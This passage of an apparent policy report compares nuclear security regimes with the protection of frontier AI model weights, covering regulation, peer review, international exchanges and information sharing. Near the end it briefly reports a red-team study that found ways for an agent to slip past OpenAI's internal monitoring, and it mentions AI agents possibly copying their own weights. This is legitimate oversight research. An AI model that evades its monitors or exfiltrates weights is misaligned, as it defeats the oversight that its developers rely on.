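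AI companies use penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a computer system with its owner's permission. Anthropic says that outside testers regularly simulate attacks on it, and that outside audits of its early plans for ASL-3 led to important suggestions. It does not report how often the simulated attacks succeeded. The NRC also keeps the details of its exercises secret, but it publishes the number of failures each year. AI companies could publish the same figure without helping thieves.

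Digital tests can be more realistic than mock gun battles. Testers can use real tools against the real system without warning the staff, and they can repeat the attack every week. A company could plant a worthless file as large as its model's weights and see whether the testers can get it out. Patient attackers are harder to imitate. Mitch and colleagues found that commercial tests typically last two or three months, whereas a team from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, spent eight months on one federal department. Government teams can also copy methods known only from secret intelligence.

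Mitch and colleagues want such teams to test AI companies, but the teams are short of staff, and cuts in 2025 left CISA's with fewer people. Companies may also be reluctant to let the government into their networks. The study suggests starting with exercises in which the attackers and the company's security staff work together openly. This would build trust, but it wouldn't test whether the staff can detect an attack they haven't been told about.

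### What makes companies comply

Companies can adopt all these practices voluntarily, and can also drop them. To learn how governments and industries make firms follow security rules, Mitch and colleagues studied what they count as seven American regimes, although one of their tables lists eight. The regimes cover nuclear plants, chemical plants, the power grid, health records, payment cards and government contractors. The study found that a regime needs four elements, and illustrates what happens when one is weak:

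- **An overseer with authority and staff.** The office that protects American health records lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints rose.
- **Clear security requirements.** The government did not update its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants for more than ten years, and some plants said that it no longer applied to them.
- **Independent checks.** Defence contractors certified their own cybersecurity until an audit in 2019 found that some lacked basic protections.
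- **Means of enforcement.** The power industry's standards body could not compel companies to follow its rules until Congress gave it legal powers in 2005.

The nuclear regulator has all four. It requires plants to report security events and performance data, which it uses to decide where to inspect. It publishes its enforcement actions and can suspend or revoke the licence a plant needs to operate. It estimates the costs of new rules and invites public comment on them. But Mitch and colleagues lacked the data to say which regime produces the best security, so their study is a better guide to obtaining compliance than to preventing theft.

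They then describe four options for AI and rate each by judgment.

| Option | Security | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards, required by law | High | High | High |
| Standards for companies that sell to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation with the government | Low | Low | Low |

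The strictest option resembles nuclear regulation. Developers of the largest models would have to submit security plans, undergo government penetration tests and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The regulator could halt training, and fines for critical violations would start at $10 million. A company can avoid the second option by not selling to the government. An industry body would understand the technology better, but members could leave if it set demanding rules. Only the strictest option could force a reluctant company to prepare for state attackers, and even it aims for roughly SL3 to SL4, short of SL5.

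### State laws and nuclear licences

American states have gone beyond voluntary cooperation but remain well short of nuclear licensing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer, including by its own staff. The developer chooses the protections and can later weaken them if it publishes the revised framework and its reasons.

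The law grew partly out of the companies' own policies. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that 11 other companies followed Anthropic in adopting such policies, which then became a basis for regulation in California and elsewhere. The main change is that a company can now be fined for breaking a promise it has published.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury, so this rule may not require a company that discovers its weights were secretly copied to report the theft until someone has been hurt, when a warning is of little use.

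New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits should expose companies that break their promises, but they will do less about companies that promised too little unless auditors also judge whether the protection is adequate.

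| | Frontier AI under these state laws | Category I nuclear material under an NRC licence |
|---|---|---|
| Permission needed to begin | No | Yes |
| Who decides which thieves to stop | The company | The regulator |
| Who checks | Independent auditors, in Illinois from 2028 | Government inspectors, including by mock attack |
| Strongest penalty | A fine | Loss of the licence |

A $1 million fine is small beside a training run that costs hundreds of millions. Bad publicity may matter more to a company that sells to banks and governments.

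### Can regulation keep up?

Critics of this approach argue that heavy regulation suits a few power stations that barely change in decades, whereas AI companies replace their models and software every few months. The neglected guidance for chemical plants supports their argument. Mitch and colleagues also warn that officials may lack the expertise to regulate AI, and that detailed rules encourage firms to complete checklists instead of thinking about security. Strict rules could also shut out small companies.

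Even the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has struggled with software. Of the 61 security findings at American nuclear power plants in 2025, 41 came from 26 cybersecurity inspections, an average of 1.6 each. Other security inspections averaged fewer than one finding per ten inspections. The NRC expects the number of cybersecurity findings to fall as the plants' cybersecurity programmes mature. AI companies know far more about computer security than most power companies, but they also face much stronger digital attackers.

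The number of companies to inspect is less of an obstacle. There are only a handful of frontier developers, fewer than the number of US nuclear power stations, so inspectors could get to know each one. Size limits can exempt small companies, as the state laws already do. A regulator can also avoid prescribing technology that will soon be out of date, because a design basis threat for AI could specify the attackers to defend against, change every year and leave engineers to choose the defences.

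Timing is a bigger problem. Under the strictest of RAND's options, a company would have 30 days to fix a critical security failure and 90 days to fix a moderate one. Ninety days is a short time for a plutonium store, but on some measures it is about as long as the best closed models now stay ahead of open-weight ones. A regulator would have to check security before a large training run begins, because a fault found afterwards might not be fixed until the model had lost most of its competitive value.

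Flexible rules also need tougher checks. At Y-12, federal officials let the contractor choose its methods and then relied on the contractor's own account of the results. The NRC is now reducing its direct inspection effort by 38%, under a law and a presidential order meant to streamline the agency. After 2028 it plans to replace its own mock attacks with a single exercise that each plant runs while inspectors watch. An AI regulator that copied this version of nuclear oversight would let companies design the tests of their own defences.

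## Peer review and exchange of security practice

A regulator can make a company fix a fault, but its inspectors rarely see how other countries handle security. Nuclear states and operators use peer review to learn from others' practice. Experts from elsewhere examine their security and advise on it. The experts can't punish anyone, and the host decides what to do with their advice.

### From invitation to confidential report

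The IAEA has run more than a hundred missions of its International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) since the mid-1990s. It can send one only at a government's request. Some months before the visit, the government meets IAEA staff to settle which sites the mission will visit and which of five modules it will cover. The modules are the national system of laws and agencies, nuclear facilities, transport, computer security, and the radioactive sources that hospitals and factories use. The IAEA then recruits a small team of regulators and security specialists from other countries.

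The team reads the host's regulations in advance and spends about two weeks interviewing officials and touring sites. It compares what it finds with INFCIRC/225 and the amended convention. It makes "recommendations" where the host falls short of international guidance, offers "suggestions" for improvement, and records "good practices" that other countries might copy. The team gives the government a draft before leaving. The IAEA keeps the final report confidential, but the host may publish it, and a few hosts, including Canada, have released edited versions.

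The host can later invite a team back to check its progress, as Switzerland did after a 2018 mission. Three Swiss agencies hosted the 12-day return visit, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The European Nuclear Society's *Successfully Concluded Three IAEA Missions to Europe* reports that the team saw significant progress on the 2018 findings but does not list them, so an outsider can learn that Swiss security improved without learning what had been wrong with it.

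That secrecy helps persuade governments to let foreigners in, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how often governments follow the advice or whether the missions make theft less likely. The team does not stage a mock attack, and a government with poor security can choose never to ask for a visit. Still, the United States hosted a mission in 2013 and China hosted one in 2017, so even rival nuclear powers have accepted the terms.

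### Why reactor operators let other companies look

Peer review of reactor safety is older and more demanding. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American reactor owners set up a shared institute to review their plants. Operators around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989, three years after Chernobyl. Engineers from other companies visit a plant, watch its staff at work and report privately to its managers.

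Nuclear plant operators accept peer review mainly because an accident at one plant can close others. In 2011, Germany ordered eight reactors to shut permanently within months of the Fukushima accident in Japan. Many power companies also serve different regions, so they don't lose customers to each other by sharing what they know. In the United States, ratings from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations affect what a plant pays for insurance, and chief executives see how their plants compare with others. Owners therefore have reasons to act on a bad review even though nobody can order them to.

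Safety reviews can also bring together experts from rival countries. The IAEA team that completed a 16-day review of a South Korean reactor in November 2026 included Chinese and American experts, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA mission sees commitment to safety at Shin Kori 2* (2026).

Nuclear operators were slower to discuss security than safety, because describing a weakness could help a thief. The World Institute for Nuclear Security opened in Vienna in 2008, with support from the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the US Department of Energy, to do for security some of what the World Association of Nuclear Operators does for safety. It runs workshops, publishes guides to good practice and offers training that leads to a professional certificate, but it does not inspect sites. At a workshop, a manager can explain how a site reduced its false alarms without saying which fence the alarms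 came from.

AI companies share part of the reactor operators' motive, since a disastrous theft from one developer could bring strict regulation on all of them. But they compete for the same customers and engineers. Reactor owners let peers inspect their plants only after public accidents such as Three Mile Island, and AI companies may never have a comparable event, because a thief can copy weights without anyone learning of it.

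### What the Nuclear Security Summits achieved

Holgate writes in *The Nuclear Security Summits* that governments mostly knew how to improve nuclear security but lacked the political will to make hard and expensive decisions. Holgate led the White House's preparations for the four summits at which President Obama tried to build that will. They took place in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016, and brought together the leaders of about 50 countries.

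Each leader was expected to bring a "house gift", a specific promise about their country's security. Groups of countries later made joint promises, known as "gift baskets", and governments reported on their progress at the next summit. The summit deadlines helped officials finish projects that had been waiting for a signature.

Tobey (2016), in *Descending From the Summit*, credits the period with the removal of all highly enriched uranium from thirteen countries and Taiwan, which put more than three tonnes of fissile material into secure storage in the United States or Russia. Thirty-two buildings that held such material got better protection, and more than 20 countries hosted or requested peer reviews. Holgate counts 935 national commitments and institutional achievements, while Tobey counts nearly 300 national commitments and nearly 50 joint ones. They evidently counted different things,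 and the uranium removals are better evidence of progress than either total.

The summits left large gaps. No treaty specifies how strong states' protection must be, so Belgium moved to post armed guards at its nuclear sites only after the Paris attacks of November 2015. Most international arrangements exclude the roughly 83% of the world's fissile material held by military programmes. Russia, the largest holder, boycotted the last summit. Even the Obama administration, in its final budget, proposed cutting funding for nuclear security cooperation by 24%.

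Regular IAEA ministerial meetings were supposed to continue the work, but in 2024 the delegations could not agree on a closing statement. Holgate says some non-aligned countries still see nuclear security as a favour to the West.

Tobey thinks countries made promises readily because a state that improves its nuclear security alone still becomes safer and loses little by going first. AI developers are in a harder position, because strict security can slow a company's engineers while its rivals keep working at full speed. A summit of AI companies might therefore produce many promises to encrypt stored weights, which is a small burden, but few to isolate research networks.

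### American and Russian laboratories

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 left its nuclear sites short of money, and Smirnov was only one of the employees whose pay lost its value. That year, the US Congress began funding work to secure Soviet weapons and material. Siegfried Hecker, then director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, first visited Russia's two equivalent laboratories in 1992.

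The scientists started with joint experiments in basic physics. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recommends starting with science because it builds trust and a working relationship. The laboratories then moved on to accounting for nuclear material and protecting it. A separate exchange from 1994 to 2005 covered the safety and security of warheads. Both sides agreed beforehand on what they could discuss, and they shared methods rather than weapon designs.

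The United States and Russia met as equals, which helped them cooperate. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, so neither needed the other's help to build a bomb. By the end of 2008, the United States had finished security upgrades at 148 Russian sites that stored weapons or nuclear material, and had supplied 160 border crossings with radiation detectors.

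The cooperation declined as political relations worsened. The agreement that covered much of the work expired in 2013, and Russia accepted only a narrower replacement. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States suspended some joint nuclear projects, and that December Russian officials told the Americans that Russia would end most of the remaining work. The fences and sensors stayed in place, but American specialists could no longer see whether anyone maintained them. In 2016, Tobey worried about budget cuts, corruption and organised crime in Russia, all of which make maintenance less certain.

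### American and Chinese laboratories

Chinese weapons scientists sought out Los Alamos soon after China and the United States established diplomatic relations in 1979. In the early 1980s, they let Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, tour their nuclear test site at Lop Nur. They asked Agnew for help with permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, but American officials refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade it.

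Civil cooperation was easier. China joined the IAEA in 1984, and American laboratories began training Chinese specialists in measuring and accounting for nuclear material. In 1994, Hecker visited the China Institute of Atomic Energy near Beijing and found its security practices "lax or non-existent". That October he went on to Mianyang, where the China Academy of Engineering Physics develops nuclear warheads. His hosts talked openly about their work and their wish to cooperate, but he did not know at the time that the academy was testing a nuclear device that week.

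In 1994, the US government approved an exchange between American and Chinese weapons laboratories, but restricted it to non-proliferation and safeguards and had officials from six agencies supervise it. The laboratories held five major workshops in the first two years. In June 1998, they spent a week in Beijing showing Chinese officials how detectors, accounts and physical barriers could work as one system.

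A US House committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing the designs of America's most advanced warheads. The New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos in March 1999. Prosecutors had Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, held in solitary confinement but never charged him with espionage. He eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret information. China broke off contact with the American laboratories.

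An official panel under Admiral David Jeremiah concluded that Chinese spies had obtained classified information about warheads, and that this had probably sped up some of China's work. It also advised the government to examine the value of scientific contacts before giving them up, but politicians ignored that advice. The exchange ended because of the theft, although nobody had traced the theft to it. Hecker writes that nobody has ever proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

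By 2004, both sides wanted to resume. The Chinese general in charge asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons programme, could persuade the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". Chinese scientists told Hecker that the Cox report had humiliated them too, because their relatives now believed their achievements were copied.

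The Americans could still work with China's civilian institutes. They strengthened protection at 11 facilities with radioactive material before the 2008 Olympics, and in 2016 they jointly opened a training centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. Hecker, who helped create the exchange and so is not a neutral judge of it, believes that it greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites. But he says the Americans don't know how much the military side adopted, because they lost contact with it after 1999. The evidence is therefore good for the civilian sites but thin for the military ones, which hold the weapons.

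One drawback of the exchange was that secrecy rules could not stop visitors from learning how American laboratories organised research. According to Hecker, Chinese visitors were more interested in this than in particular secrets, and the academy at Mianyang later rebuilt itself along similar lines. A visiting AI engineer could likewise learn a lot from how a developer runs its experiments, without seeing any weights.

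Official cooperation has since stopped again, which NTI (2026) attributes to strategic competition. In July 2026, NTI and two Chinese organisations brought experts from both countries together at the training centre for an unofficial dialogue that has been held several times since 2018. Thorpe, who also writes for NTI, thinks the experts still have plenty to agree on. They can exchange ideas and maintain relationships, but they can't commit their governments.

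### Simple techniques and complicated ones

In *Keep your enemies safer*, Ding asks why states have helped their rivals with some nuclear safety and security technologies and withheld others. Earlier explanations stressed the political drawbacks of helping and the risk of spreading weapons. Ding adds that the complexity of the technology also matters. States can share a simple technique through a conversation or a short paper, but a complicated one depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working together. It is also harder to teach without revealing secrets about the weapon it protects, so sharing it takes years of contact between scientists who trust each other.

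Early coded locks on nuclear weapons were fairly simple, and the Americans could explain them to the Soviet Union in the early 1960s without compromising sensitive information (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). Engineers built later versions deep into the warhead, so anyone explaining those locks has to explain part of the bomb as well.

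| Possible recipient | Technology | Relations between scientists | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | Simple locks | Some contact, and little more needed | Shared the basic designs |
| Russia, from the 1990s | Complex warhead safety and security | Close, after years of joint work | Shared methods |
| China, 1990s | Complex locks | New and closely supervised | Withheld them |
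| Pakistan, after 2001 | Complex locks | Few earlier contacts | Withheld them |

The pattern fits Ding's argument, but four cases are too few to show whether complexity or politics explains it. The Cox report ended the Chinese exchange before the scientists had time to build the trust that Ding thinks necessary. American officials had already refused Agnew's request on legal grounds, without finding out whether a simple lock would be enough. Refusing may not have kept the technology from China, since Hecker and his colleagues thought in 1994 that Russia might already have helped China.

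RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies these lessons to AI. It recommends that American and Chinese experts start meeting now, because governments may need to cooperate later and trust takes time to build. It also warns that much safety technology can make AI more capable. For example, a developer can use a test of a model's hacking skills to train those skills. Chinese researchers will probably discover most American methods eventually, but a lead of even a few months could matter.

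For this reason, RAND considers it safer to begin with topics such as risk management, agreed danger thresholds and incident reporting. The United States might also learn from China about incident reporting, since all three of China's AI regulations in force at the time required some form of it. Bucknall and colleagues think shared protocols and ways of verifying agreements are also suitable, but warn that a partner could hide a backdoor in any system the two sides build together.

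Both works are mainly about making AI behave safely, but Ding's distinction applies equally to protecting weights. The rule that two people should approve every copy takes one sentence to explain. Helping someone build a secure weight module would take years of joint engineering, and the helper would probably reveal weaknesses in its own hardware along the way.

### Exchange among AI companies

The members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. The agreement can cover attacks on model weights, but each company decides what to report and nobody visits to check.

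In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center under the Department of Homeland Security. American banks have had a similar centre since 1999. The AI centre would warn operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, about AI-related threats, so protecting developers' weights is not its main purpose. The government can also warn companies directly, as it did in its September advisory on distillation.

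Two developers have let outsiders work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six employees of METR, the model-testing organisation, access similar to that of its own staff. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named four groups that would work there within agreed limits: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

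These groups specialise in how models behave and what happens inside them, not in protecting data centres from spies. The table compares what each arrangement examines.

| Arrangement | Main subject | Examines the security of weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Threats and flaws that members choose to report | No, though members can share warnings about attacks |
| Planned US centre | Threats to critical infrastructure | No |
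| METR at Anthropic | Model behaviour and the company's controls on it | Only where a model might be the thief |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Model behaviour and internal workings | Only where a model might be the thief |
| Hired penetration testers | The company's own networks | Yes, but the results usually stay private |

The two subjects overlap when a company's own AI agents might copy its weights. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026) describes how two researchers, one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that watches OpenAI's agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it and discovered that it did not cover reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. This is a good example of peer review because outsiders found a gap, the company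 acted on it, and the public can read about both.

There appears to be no comparable public review of whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights. Anthropic dismissed RAND's December ratings because RAND had prepared them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. A team modelled on an IPPAS mission would have that access. It could give the company a full report and publish only a short summary, including whether the company had fixed the faults found on the previous visit.

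A peer review team would be hard to staff because the people who best understand how to protect a frontier model work for its developer's competitors, and they might see the developer's research plans during the review. The team could instead draw on cloud security specialists, former intelligence staff and engineers from developers' suppliers, all barred from working for a competitor for some time afterwards.

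### The limits set by competition law

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but ordinary warnings about hackers should be safe. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law, and Congress added an explicit exemption in 2015. But Congress let that exemption lapse for six weeks in late 2025 and then renewed it only temporarily, which gives cautious company lawyers a reason to hesitate over sharing.

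A joint promise to adopt expensive security is riskier. If the leading developers agreed not to release a model until its weights had SL4 protection, no company would fall behind its competitors by being careful, a problem the nuclear states in Tobey's account never had. But the companies would also have agreed to delay their products, and customers could argue that they did so to avoid competing.

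In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

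In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for companies to exchange threat reports and test methods. A common minimum standard that slows every company down would be legally safer as a government rule, because companies can obey a law without making an agreement with one another.

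### What to share, and with whom

How much an owner can safely share depends on the partner and the information. The nuclear exchanges suggest roughly the following division for weights.

| Information | Domestic competitors | Allies | Rival states |
|---|---|---|---|
| General principles, such as limiting who can read weights | Publish | Publish | Publish |
| Test methods | Share methods, keep results private | Share, and run joint exercises | Share simple checklists, withhold attack tools |
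| Incident reports | Share quickly, through a neutral body that removes names | Share, including some classified details | Share warnings about criminals and flaws in common software |
| Site details, such as network maps and alarm coverage | Show only to independent reviewers | Show only to a few vetted reviewers | Withhold |

General security principles still work when an attacker knows them, but details about a specific site mostly help the attacker. Test methods fall in between. A guide to running a realistic exercise is harmless, but software that finds holes in one company's network will find them in another's. Even between allies, the owner of a security report has to consider how well the partner keeps secrets, because an attacker can steal the report from whichever of them protects it less well.

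Incident reports lose value quickly, so speed matters more than detail. A developer that has found an intruder can tell others which flaw the intruder used without revealing how it detected the intrusion. The most useful report to share with a rival state may be that criminals have stolen a model. Governments on bad terms with one another set a precedent by all reporting missing nuclear material to the IAEA's trafficking database. A report of stolen weights would give the other government time to prepare, though it could not help anyone recover every copy.

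### Could better security make matters worse?

Some people object that security advice can increase the danger it is meant to reduce. RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which may encourage people to drive faster. American officials similarly feared that if Pakistan had better locks on its nuclear weapons, it would keep them closer to readiness and the overall risk would rise. A developer that trusted its security might likewise train a dangerous model sooner.

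Sharing security practices can also protect a lead that some would rather not protect. A government that helps a rival country's developer secure its model weights also shuts out its own spies. Critics of the leading American companies could similarly object that public help with security would protect a private advantage.

Poor security can also push developers to hurry. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival and wants to spend three months on testing. If its weights are secure, it can do so and still be three months ahead. If it expects the rival to steal the model, it can't count on that lead and may release the model at once to earn what it can. Theft can also add a competitor that paid nothing to train the model.

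Nobody has measured which effect is stronger. The Soviet arsenal kept growing after the Americans explained their locks in the 1960s, but it would very probably have grown anyway. The reply also assumes that a company with a secure lead will use some of it for caution, which a company under pressure from investors may not do. A government that offers a developer classified help with SL4 or SL5 could therefore ask for something in return, such as a fixed period of testing before release. It could not set such a condition on advice that anyone can download.
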